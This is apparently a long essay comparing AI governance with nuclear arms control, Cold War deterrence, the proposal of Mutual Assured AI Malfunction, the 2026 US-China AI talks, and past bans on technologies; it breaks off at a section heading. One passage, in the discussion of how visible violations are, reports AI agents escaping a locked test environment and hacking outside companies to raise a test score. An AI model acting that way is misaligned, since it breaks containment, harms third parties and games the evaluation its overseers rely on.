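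Röhrlich, a historian at the University of Vienna who has written a history of the IAEA, criticizes the comparison's account of nuclear history. She calls it too simple to say that the shock of the bombings convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several prominent people of the early nuclear age thought they could not prevent that spread. The IAEA opened more than a decade after the bombings, and Eisenhower had mixed motives for proposing it. He wanted to limit the spread of weapons, but also to make nuclear technology respectable, shift public attention from weapons to nuclear power, and shape the new international order.

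The dates support her. The Baruch Plan failed within seventeen months of Hiroshima, while memories of the bombing were fresh, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force nearly 25 years after the bombing. A shock was clearly not enough to produce an agreement. It is harder to say whether governments could have reached one without a shock, since nuclear history offers no example. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which brought the superpowers close to war, probably did more for the treaty than the bombings had.

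### The line between peaceful and dangerous uses

Röhrlich argues that governments negotiated the boundary between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology rather than finding it in the technology itself, and that most of the crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were arguments about where it lay. She is responding to the common criticism that nuclear technology has a clear boundary of this kind and AI has none. She adds that governments adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones.

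The UN's *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1946) already found an "intimate relation" between peaceful nuclear work and the work that leads to weapons. Later agreements drew the line between the two in places that now look odd. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised its members the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers hoped to use for digging canals and harbours. India called its 1974 test a peaceful explosion, and the plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The treaty sets no limit on enrichment, and Iran has long argued that it has a right to enrich uranium for power stations. In 2015 negotiators settled on a limit of 3.67% for Iran, far below the roughly 90% that bomb-makers prefer. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later enriched to 60%.

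Röhrlich's examples show that AI negotiators would not need a natural boundary before they could start, but not that they would find one as useful as the 3.67% limit on uranium enrichment. An inspector can measure enrichment with an instrument, and the figure will mean the same thing in twenty years. Governments could agree on a list of forbidden abilities for AI models, such as designing a pathogen, but inspectors would have to test for them, and a small change in how they word a question can greatly alter the result. The compute needed to reach a given ability also keeps falling.

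An AI agreement would therefore need a line that members could redraw regularly. Afina and Lewis point to the International Telecommunication Union, whose members revise the rules for radio frequencies at conferences held every three or four years. That interval is about as long as ChatGPT has been available.

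## Arms races and deterrence as models for AI rivalry

If the United States and China can't agree on inspections, each still has to decide how to respond to the other's AI. Politicians and strategists often look for guidance in the Cold War, including the deterrence that many people credit with keeping the arms race from ending in war.

### Arms race or technology race

In an arms race, states that regard each other as enemies rapidly increase or improve their weapons, each in response to what the other has or may soon have. The strategist Colin Gray proposed a similar definition in 1971. When one side builds new missiles, the other becomes less safe and builds more of its own. In a technology race, companies or countries compete to invent something first or to sell the best version. The losers miss out on money and prestige, but they can often buy or copy the invention, and the winner's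 success usually doesn't make them less safe.

Much of the competition in AI is a technology race over products, such as translation programs, that don't endanger people in rival countries. Scholars such as Matthijs Maas (2019), Heather Roff (2019) and Paul Scharre (2021) therefore apply the phrase "arms race" only to military uses of AI or reject it altogether. The usual reasons are that AI is a general-purpose technology, mostly in private hands, and that it gives rivals no stock of weapons to count and match. Scharre added that arms races show up in military budgets, and that AI made up a very small share of American defence spending when he wrote.

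Military use of AI has grown since. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, points to the "AI acceleration strategy" that the Pentagon announced in January 2026, and to its Maven software, which had more than 20,000 military users by May 2025. During the American and Israeli war against Iran, Maven and Anthropic's Claude model together helped officers find targets. Ferguson suspects that press reports exaggerated AI's importance in that war, but he expects them to frighten America's adversaries anyway. Civilians also use Claude, for writing and programming, so a foreign government can't easily tell whether a new data centre is a threat.

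Governments have also raced against rivals that were behind. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By late 1961, American intelligence had concluded that the Soviets had only a handful of intercontinental missiles, fewer than the United States. The United States still went on to deploy a thousand Minuteman missiles. Officials could make a similar mistake if they assume that China is in an AI arms race.

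### Manhattan Projects for AI

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" the first recommendation in its 2024 report. The aim was to beat China to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the commission described as AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. It wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give AI supplies its highest priority rating. The plan shared the original project's race against an enemy, public money and first claim on scarce materials, but left out government ownership. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out at the time that the report gave little evidence that China's government was itself racing towards AGI.

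President Trump's executive order launching the Genesis Mission in November 2025 compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but the goal was faster scientific research, not superintelligence. Under the order, the Department of Energy was to connect the supercomputers and data of the national laboratories, some of which began as Manhattan Project sites, and use them to train AI models for work in fields such as nuclear fusion and new materials. Supporting the Genesis Mission is therefore no particular reason to support the commission's plan, even though both invoke the Manhattan Project.

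Physicists could tell that the Manhattan Project had succeeded when the bomb exploded. Nobody has an equally clear test for AGI, so a government could declare success too early or keep spending for years. The wartime project was also a race against a German programme that had stalled.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a different objection, that a rival such as China would try to stop such a project if it believed the project might give the United States permanent dominance or produce an AI that nobody could control. The project would also be hard to hide because it would need enormous data centres, just as the Manhattan Project was hard to hide from Soviet spies. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper was published.

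### The conditions for mutual assured destruction

They base their alternative on a comparison with mutual assured destruction (MAD). Under MAD, each side can absorb a surprise nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker, so neither has a reason to strike first. In the 1960s the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, judged that being able to kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry would be enough to deter an attack. Donald Brennan, an analyst who opposed the policy, coined the acronym.

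It depended on at least three conditions.

1. Retaliatory forces had to survive. In the 1950s a surprise attack might have destroyed American bombers on the ground. From 1960 the United States also kept missiles on submarines, which an enemy could not reliably find.
2. The victim had to know who had attacked. Radar and satellites could trace a ballistic missile to where it came from, and very few countries had any.
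3. Each side had to see what the other could do. Satellites photographed missile silos and bomber bases, so neither government had to take the other's word for its strength.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford adds a clear red line, an act that everyone agrees would trigger the response. A nuclear attack is an extremely clear red line.

Even with these conditions in place, MAD was less reliable than the theory suggests. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. We also can't prove that MAD prevented a war, since the two sides may have had other reasons to avoid one.

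### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues call their version of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. If every major power expects this, none should make the attempt. Rivals could start with spying and covert interference, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally physical attacks if the state did not back down. *Superintelligence Strategy* presents this partly as a prediction of what states will do anyway. It also recommends ways to make the situation safer, such as agreeing on red lines and letting rivals verify what happens in data centres.

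The similar names hide large differences, which Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, acknowledge.

| | MAD | MAIM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | A project that might lead to AI dominance |
| When rivals act | Afterwards, in retaliation | Beforehand, to prevent success |
| What the offender loses | Its cities | Its AI project, and more if the conflict escalates |
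| What has to stay vulnerable | Both populations | Both sides' data centres |
| What rivals have to observe | Missiles and bombers | Research inside data centres |

Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics are wrong to judge Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) by the conditions for mutual assured destruction (MAD). Preemptive sabotage doesn't require a retaliatory force that can survive a first strike, and they argue that it can deter even if the victim never learns who did it. This is a fair answer, but it means that MAD's apparent success in the Cold War is little evidence for MAIM, because the two work in different ways.

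Attempts to stop nuclear programmes are a better comparison, though their record is mixed. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves mention American action against Iran's programme. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites and raised the possibility of joint action with Moscow. They decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded that the raid had turned an unfocused Iraqi effort into a determined secret weapons programme.

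The Chinese case counts against the prediction that no great power would stay passive, but not decisively, because China's first bomb did not threaten American survival. A superintelligence that could disarm a country's rivals would threaten their survival, and their governments might then take risks that President Johnson refused to take.

### A model of the threat

A little arithmetic helps to show what such a threat has to achieve. Suppose that a racing state gains *G* if it succeeds and loses *L* if its rivals stop it, which happens with probability *s*. If it doesn't race, it gains and loses nothing. Its expected payoff from racing is (1 − *s*)*G* − *sL*. Racing is a bad bet when this is below zero, which means when

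*s* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

The values below are only for illustration, and nobody knows the real ones.

| What the racing state loses if stopped | *G* | *L* | *s* must exceed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Little more than if it had never started | 100 | 5 | 95% |
| Expensive equipment and years of work | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| Losses on the scale of nuclear war | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |

Even an unlikely nuclear response can deter, but sabotage has to be close to certain to deter a state that would lose only its AI project. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, make this objection without the algebra. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a state that halts its AI programme is about as badly off as one whose programme is sabotaged, since it loses the programme either way, as in the top row of the table.

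A rival would find it hard to make sabotage that reliable, because it would have to notice the project in time, dare to act, and succeed. If the chances of these are 90%, 90% and 80%, the chance of all three is about 65%, just short of the two-thirds in the second row. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project, because developers can go back to an earlier saved version of a model. It estimates that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games its author had seen, which he calls a limited sample, the United States and China routinely sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both carried on more slowly.

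The model also leaves out a state's fear that its rival will win. Suppose the state values that defeat at −100 and expects it whether it stays out of the race or is stopped. Winning is then worth another 100 because it avoids defeat, and with *L* at 50 the required probability rises from 67% to 80%. This extra motive disappears if the state trusts that sabotage will stop its rival as well. The theory therefore depends heavily on the threat being mutual, because if only one side can carry it out, the other has good reason to race.

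MIRI notes that risk-averse leaders might hold back at a lower probability than the arithmetic requires. Rivals could also raise *L* by threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI. Strategists call this deterrence by punishment, as opposed to deterrence by denial, which only threatens to make the project fail. MIRI thinks that MAIM would probably need punishment to work, and that punishment would make it much more dangerous. A higher *L* may also lower *s*, because larger threats are harder to believe. Ferguson recalls Henry Kissinger's 1957 argument that the threat of all-out nuclear war lacked credibility because carrying it out risked Armageddon.

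### Red lines in AI research

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a red line at "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems. MIRI gives several reasons why a foreign government, which would have to rely on spies, would struggle to see a developer cross it. AI takes over research gradually, so no single step would clearly justify an attack. A model that a company builds to write better software also gets better at AI research, even if nobody intended that. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can add to its abilities after training.

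MIRI also criticizes the proposal as circular. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept inspections, but without inspections a rival may not know when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line can be vague and still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has brought down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja add that governments could make the line clearer over time by talking to each other, and that small acts of sabotage would serve as warnings. They answer the objection that recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks by saying that most projections are for months or years.

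The power grid is a weak example, though, because a government knows when it is ordering an attack on a grid, even if it doesn't know how the victim will respond. A government whose companies are automating their research step by step may not realise that it is near the line, and then the threat can't influence it. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can watch, but this would also delay useful AI. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states could choose earlier red lines if recursion turned out to be too late, so the disagreement is partly about how much progress to give up for a line that rivals can see.

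### The pressure to strike early

Rehman and colleagues fear that a government with poor intelligence would attack too soon, and Jason Ross Arnold warns that a sudden advance could catch a rival off guard. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race for superintelligence creates these dangers with or without MAIM. They argue that MAIM reduces them by giving states warnings, graduated responses and verification to use before they resort to missiles.

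They are right that states would have a motive for sabotage even if nobody had written down the theory. But the graduated responses work only while data centres remain easy to sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the only threat left would be a missile strike, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. A government that expected its rival to harden its data centres would have a reason to act before the work was finished.

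Under MAIM, states should therefore not harden their projects so much that rivals would see it as a drastic escalation. The superpowers did something similar in 1972, when they agreed to limit their defences against missiles so that each stayed open to retaliation. AI companies would find this much harder, because they also have to protect their model weights from criminals, and rival states could mistake that security for preparation for a race.

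### Ferguson's case for détente

Ferguson, of Stanford's Hoover Institution, wants the superpowers to agree to slow down. He compares 2026 to the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949. His main evidence is Mythos, an Anthropic model that found serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. He estimated that China would have no comparable model for at least six months. He calls the comparison "admittedly imperfect", and a lead of several months is far shorter than the four-year American monopoly.

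He worries that China may act before the United States can use its advantage. He thinks the most obvious move would be to gain control of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. China might not have to invade, since it could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and dare the United States to resist. This is speculation about motives, but it adds a point missing from arguments about data centres, which is that a country losing an AI race can respond somewhere else entirely.

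Ferguson also argues that the United States can't afford an unlimited race. It has spent more on interest than on defence since 2024, and the war with Iran used up weapons that will take many months to replace. He proposes an arms control agreement covering AI, in which the two countries would use their joint lead to keep models as capable as Mythos from spreading. American companies would separately make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

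He writes that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits on its arsenal until it had caught up, so the major agreements had to wait until the 1970s. He thinks China should want talks now because it is behind and therefore exposed to an American attack. But being behind also gives a country a reason to hurry. The Soviet Union was just as exposed in 1946, and it rejected the Baruch Plan and built a bomb.

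His plan to stop the spread of such models has little time to work. He cites Anthropic's estimate that others, including makers of open models, would match Mythos within six to eighteen months. Détente with the Soviet Union did not end the nuclear competition. The 1972 agreement on offensive weapons froze the number of missile launchers, but both sides then fitted more warheads to each missile.

### The US-China dialogue in late 2026

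The two governments did start talking about AI that autumn. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) reported exchanges during trade consultations shortly before Xi Jinping visited Washington in September. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported that the two sides agreed at the summit to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. The White House calls the November talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

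According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that it should prevent misunderstandings and let the two countries compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Each would also alert the other directly to serious incidents. Six days later the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips again, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

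Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. That day Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit there that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, Interfax-Ukraine reported. The next day he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details about them or about when the two countries would negotiate them. The two statements are compatible if he objects only to international bodies.

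In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says the presidents agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first rule might require a person to approve every strike, while the second could let a machine choose the individual targets once a commander has approved the operation.

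The Chinese account is vaguer. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should cooperate to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide on life and death") notes that China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. It adds that Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would go further, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

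The incident channel is the most concrete result so far. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis and nine years before they first limited their long-range missiles. A similar channel for AI could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, which would reduce the danger of early strikes. But the two governments have not announced any limit on what either may build, or said which AI projects they would find intolerable. Their presidents plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs also undecided.

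## Technologies that were restrained or given up

Governments and scientists have sometimes held back from technologies they could have had. These cases test the claim that no government could keep a promise to build less AI, because somebody will always build whatever can be built. Many people hold this inevitability claim, which takes a premise from the argument about nuclear knowledge, that someone will want to build the thing, and applies it to every technology. The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but neither has agreed to build less of it.

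The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that people would create an intelligence greater than their own and lose the ability to foresee what came next. He wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", even if every government understood the threat and lived in deadly fear of it. He argued that advances in automation bring such economic, military or even artistic advantages that passing laws against them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

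His reason doesn't support so strong a conclusion. If all governments were terrified, the "someone else" would have to be a private group hiding from all of them, which would be hard if it needed a data centre to train its model. His reason is much stronger in the world as it is, where only some governments are frightened.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture" is more cautious. As Sandberg presents it in *Differential Technology Development*, the conjecture holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that a possible technology could provide, unless research effectively stops. The conjecture has no deadline, so the mechanical calculating machine that Charles Babbage designed in the 1820s counts in its favour, even though a museum finished most of it only in 1991. A ban that held for two centuries would not refute the conjecture, but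 it would matter a great deal to the people living in that time. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complains that people who worry about AI often treat a temporary delay as if it had no value.

People also act on the claim, which can make it come true. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who observe that when influential people believe technology drives history, their belief has real consequences whether or not it is true. For example, Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb once he heard that the Soviet Union could build one.

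### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. Some feared that a modified microbe might escape and cause cancer. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or adding DNA from animal viruses. The moratorium had no legal force. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer 2024), a RAND Corporation study, cites Berg's later statement that university and industrial laboratories all observed it. Berg had a stake in the moratorium's reputation, but nobody has produced evidence of a serious violation.

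The voluntary pause on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, mostly scientists but also lawyers, journalists and officials, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume. They matched the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They kept a few experiments off limits. American guidelines followed in 1976, and officials relaxed them over the next few years as the feared accidents did not happen.

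Asilomar is therefore a precedent for pausing a technology, but a poor one for giving it up. Vermeer attributes its success to a small community that agreed on the risks and kept to technical questions of safety. Biologists had a harder time repeating it for human embryos. Some called for a moratorium after the gene-editing tool CRISPR made it possible to alter DNA that children would inherit. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of edited babies anyway. He had broken Chinese rules and went to prison for three years, but other researchers had known of his work and not stopped him.

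### Biological weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. His advisers considered the weapons slow and unreliable, and they saw a danger in developing a cheap weapon of mass destruction that poorer countries could copy. The country also had nuclear weapons to deter attack. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 then banned its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons.

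The Soviet Union helped write the convention and then broke it. Soon after signing, it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug industry and employed tens of thousands of people at its height, partly to apply the new genetics to weapons. Five Soviet scientists attended Asilomar, and Vermeer notes that their delegation joined the consensus on safety there. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned the size of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

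This is the best evidence for Vinge's mechanism, since one superpower's restraint did not lead the other to hold back. But it does not show that the ban was useless, because the American programme stayed closed and no army has openly used biological weapons since. The convention failed to stop a government that wanted the weapons, could hide them in ordinary-looking laboratories, and knew that no inspector would come.

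### Blinding lasers and human cloning

Governments adopted a ban on blinding laser weapons on 13 October 1995, and it took effect on 30 July 1998. Several armies had been working on such lasers, and a Chinese company was already showing one at arms fairs. The Red Cross, which had campaigned for the ban, welcomed the prohibition of a weapon "before a stream of victims gave visible proof of its tragic effects". The ban has held for three decades, but it was easy to accept because armies have many other ways to disable a soldier. It covers only weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, and Sandberg notes that armies have since developed lasers that dazzle people or blind sensors, which may partly circumvent the ban.

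Human cloning looked much closer to inevitable. After scientists in Scotland announced the cloned sheep Dolly in February 1997, commentators expected human clones to follow. David Karpf's *The myth of technological inevitability* cites a magazine essay from that June in which Nathan Myhrvold, then Microsoft's chief technology officer, called fear of clones "just another form of racism". Dozens of countries banned reproductive cloning. Governments failed to agree on a treaty, partly because some also wanted to ban cloning embryos for research, and the UN adopted a non-binding declaration instead in 2005. Nearly thirty years after Dolly, nobody has shown that a cloned human exists.

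Sandberg thinks the bans succeeded simply because very few people want a clone. That is probably most of the explanation. Couples who can't conceive have other treatments, and cloning fails so often in animals that a doctor who tried it on people would risk many miscarriages and children born with serious health problems. But the bans and the stigma around cloning also help keep demand low, so it's hard to tell how many people would want it if it were legal and respectable.

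### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

The most romantic example is Noel Perrin's account of how Japan gave up guns. Perrin, an American professor of English, wrote *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) to tell readers worried about nuclear weapons that a country had once turned away from an advanced weapon. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them in huge numbers. In Perrin's account, the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, then licensed gunmaking and bought fewer and fewer guns, and the sword regained its place. He attributed this to the pride of a large warrior class, the beauty and symbolic value of swords, and the difficulty of invading Japan. Guns became widespread again only after American warships arrived in 1853.

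Historians of Japan have disputed much of this. The shoguns controlled and registered guns but never abolished them. Lords kept guns in their armouries, and warriors continued to study gunnery. The historian David Howell describes farmers using large numbers of guns to scare off boar and deer. Orders fell mainly because the civil wars had ended, and Japan, at peace for two centuries, needed few new weapons of any kind. Perrin's story still shows that a strong government with no rivals at home and no enemy offshore could let a military technology stagnate, but only until better-armed foreigners arrived.

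The story survives in shortened form. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists "a 250-year Tokugawa Shogunate firearms ban" among its examples. Specialists also find that other famous bans were more limited than people assume. Sandberg warns that there is scant evidence for the comprehensive ban on printing that people often attribute to the Ottoman Empire.

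### Five features, and where AI falls

Five features explain much of why restraint was easier in some of these cases than in others. The entries below are judgements, and a specialist could dispute several.

| Case | Demand | Substitutes | Capable actors | Visibility of violations | Cost of waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Strong among scientists | Safer experiments | Few laboratories | Fairly high, since scientists publish | A few months |
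| Biological weapons | Weak in the US, strong in the USSR | Nuclear weapons | Many states | Very low | Low for nuclear powers |
| Blinding lasers | Moderate | Many other weapons | Several armies | High once used | Low |
| Human cloning | Very low | Fertility treatment | Many clinics in principle | High if anyone boasts | Low |
| Tokugawa guns | Low in peacetime | Swords and bows | One government in control | Fairly high | Low until 1853 |
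| Frontier AI, 2026 | Very strong | Older and narrower models | Several leaders, more close behind | Data centres high, their use low | High for anyone who waits alone |

The biggest difference between AI and the technologies that were successfully restrained is demand. Nobody ever spent hundreds of billions of dollars on cloning people, but companies now spend that much on AI data centres, and armies want AI too.

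Less capable AI models can substitute for the most capable ones in some uses. A hospital that wants a model to read scans doesn't need one that can also do AI research, and a pause on the most capable models would leave today's models in use. Biologists at Asilomar accepted a similar substitute when they agreed to use weakened bacteria. Less capable models would satisfy few developers, though, because companies that sell general-purpose models compete on having the best one.

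The number of capable actors matters even if almost all of them are careful. Suppose each has a 10% chance of breaking a moratorium, independently of the others. With five, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With fifty, it is over 99%. Sandberg likewise argues that a large enough group will always contain some outliers. In reality the choices aren't independent, and one defection would make others more likely. For AI, the number of capable actors depends on what a moratorium covers. Only a few companies can train a frontier model today, but the makers of the best open-weight models are only months behind.

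Inspectors could find a large cluster of chips but couldn't see from outside what it was computing. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* contrasts this with nuclear power, where a reactor can be detected while it is still half-built, whereas a data centre training a dangerous model may look just like one updating a search engine. Developers don't always notice violations inside their own facilities either. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment in July and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI says it took about a week to find out that its agents were responsible.

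Waiting would delay medicines and other benefits, and Grace acknowledges that some people hope advanced AI will arrive in time to save their lives. A company or country that waits alone would also fall behind its competitors. A six-month pause by American companies would be longer than their average lead over open-weight models this year. The lead might shrink more slowly than the length of the pause suggests, because some followers learn from the leaders' published models, but American officials would not want to rely on that.

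AI therefore resembles the Soviet side of the biological weapons case more than it resembles cloning or lasers. The main exception is that only a few companies can train the strongest models, and they need large data centres to do it. Sandberg concludes from a longer list of bans that they can work when the infrastructure is large, expensive and visible, when few people want the technology, or when a single authority decides and enforces. They tend to fail when a technology is light and easy to spread, and he adds that none has been completely effective. Frontier training meets the infrastructure condition, but a published model doesn't.

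### Maas, AI Impacts and Vermeer

Maas says his working list of restrained or abandoned technologies has about 160 candidates, many of which still need much more analysis. They include Edward Teller's plan for a 10-gigaton bomb, radiological "death dust", nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet forerunner of the internet. Most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered ended without a bomb, though South Africa built bombs before giving them up. Maas's list also includes an AI programme. In the early 1990s, the Pentagon's research agency closed a ten-year effort to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing.

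The reasons vary widely. English investors avoided mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Other projects ended because of cost, rivalry between departments or a change of government, and only a few because officials worried about the danger, a treaty or public opinion. In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas argues that this should make people less pessimistic, since a technology can fail to appear for many reasons besides being impossible, and law or politics might influence each of them. But most of these reasons had little to do with caution, and it would make little sense to rely on something like rivalry between departments when planning how to restrain a technology.

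He doesn't claim that AI would be easy to stop. Technologies that states gave up unilaterally often needed long, uncertain development with nothing to sell along the way, belonged to a single institution that could cancel them, or repelled the public. AI companies sell products at every stage of development, no single institution can cancel the field, and hundreds of millions of people use their products.

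AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace helped to found, uses a stricter definition. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back out of concern for harm to others. This excludes projects that failed or cost too much. AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger has investigated three cases. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists these along with a larger number that nobody on the project has yet examined.

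- Geoengineering: spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet might be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost perhaps a thousandth of that. Scientists and environmental groups have blocked even small experiments. Opponents say that nobody has shown it to be safe, which is partly because of the missing experiments.
- Nuclear power: Italy banned it, and safety rules in the United States multiplied the cost of building a plant by about ten, on AI Impacts' figures. Because companies built fewer plants, they also had fewer chances to learn to build them cheaply.
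- Challenge trials: deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought COVID vaccines forward by more than a month. Ethics boards, which take the blame for a death in a trial but not for deaths caused by delay, have made such trials rare.

For society as a whole, these cases answer the objection that people only give up technologies they don't want. They are weaker evidence that any particular decision-maker was tempted. A drug company would not have collected most of the value of the lives saved by an earlier vaccine, and no oil company would have received the trillions from a cooler planet. AI Impacts calls this gap between the value to society and the value to the decision-maker the biggest reason to doubt its cases. It also expects the value of AI to be easier to collect than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, which would make AI harder to restrain. It isn't sure how AI compares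 with drug development.

AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulators can prevent innovation much more easily than they can prevent an existing technology from spreading. When the designs and skills already exist and the benefits are obvious, many people know what a ban would deny them. This favours acting on AI abilities before any model has them, and fits the evidence that nobody can recall an open-weight model once it has been released. It offers little hope of restraining AI in general, which is no longer an early idea that a small research community could treat as taboo. Climate scientists treated geoengineering that way until the editor of a major journal broke the taboo in 2006.

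Vermeer compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and finds that none of them fits all of AI. He would match the method of control to the kind of AI. Something like nuclear controls might suit systems that are dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that officials can monitor. Industry standards could govern low-risk systems, as they did the internet. AI that is dangerous but cheap to build is the hard case, and for this he offers encryption as a warning. Export controls failed to keep strong encryption from determined users, and American software companies lost sales because of them. The weakened versions these companies made for foreign customers left security holes that lasted for decades.

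His treatment of genetic engineering is less convincing. He classes it as not dual-use because he treats biological weapons as a separate subject, but the Soviet programme was applying the same techniques to weapons during the period when he counts their governance as a success. The Asilomar guidelines controlled the risk of accidents, which scientists feared, but did nothing to stop a state from using the techniques to cause harm deliberately.

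### What a list of successes can prove

All of these collections start from cases in which somebody held back. One such case is enough to refute the claim that people build everything they can. But the collections can't show how often restraint works, because that also requires counting failed attempts, and Sandberg lists many, from recreational drugs to file sharing. Even if all 160 of Maas's cases held up, the success rate would be 80% if there were 40 failures and 8% if there were 1,840.

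Maas sees a bias in the opposite direction. People remember the weapons that armies built, while a proposal that nobody pursued gets a footnote at most. Historians also tend to assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked. He is right that this hides some cases of restraint, but it must also hide many projects that really were hopeless, and nobody knows the proportion of each.

The objection about demand has to be checked case by case. He says the electric car, one of his own examples, lost ground in the early twentieth century because drivers came to see petrol engines as more masculine. But petrol cars also went much farther between stops, which was reason enough for most buyers. Grace accepts that nobody builds useless machines, but argues that an AI that would probably destroy its makers along with everyone else is useless to them too, so no deep economic force is pushing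 them to build it. This argument works only if the makers believe the danger is that great. Many developers think it is small, or expect to handle it better than their rivals would, so they will still feel the full temptation to build such an AI.

### From the 2023 pause letter to "Pacing the Frontier"

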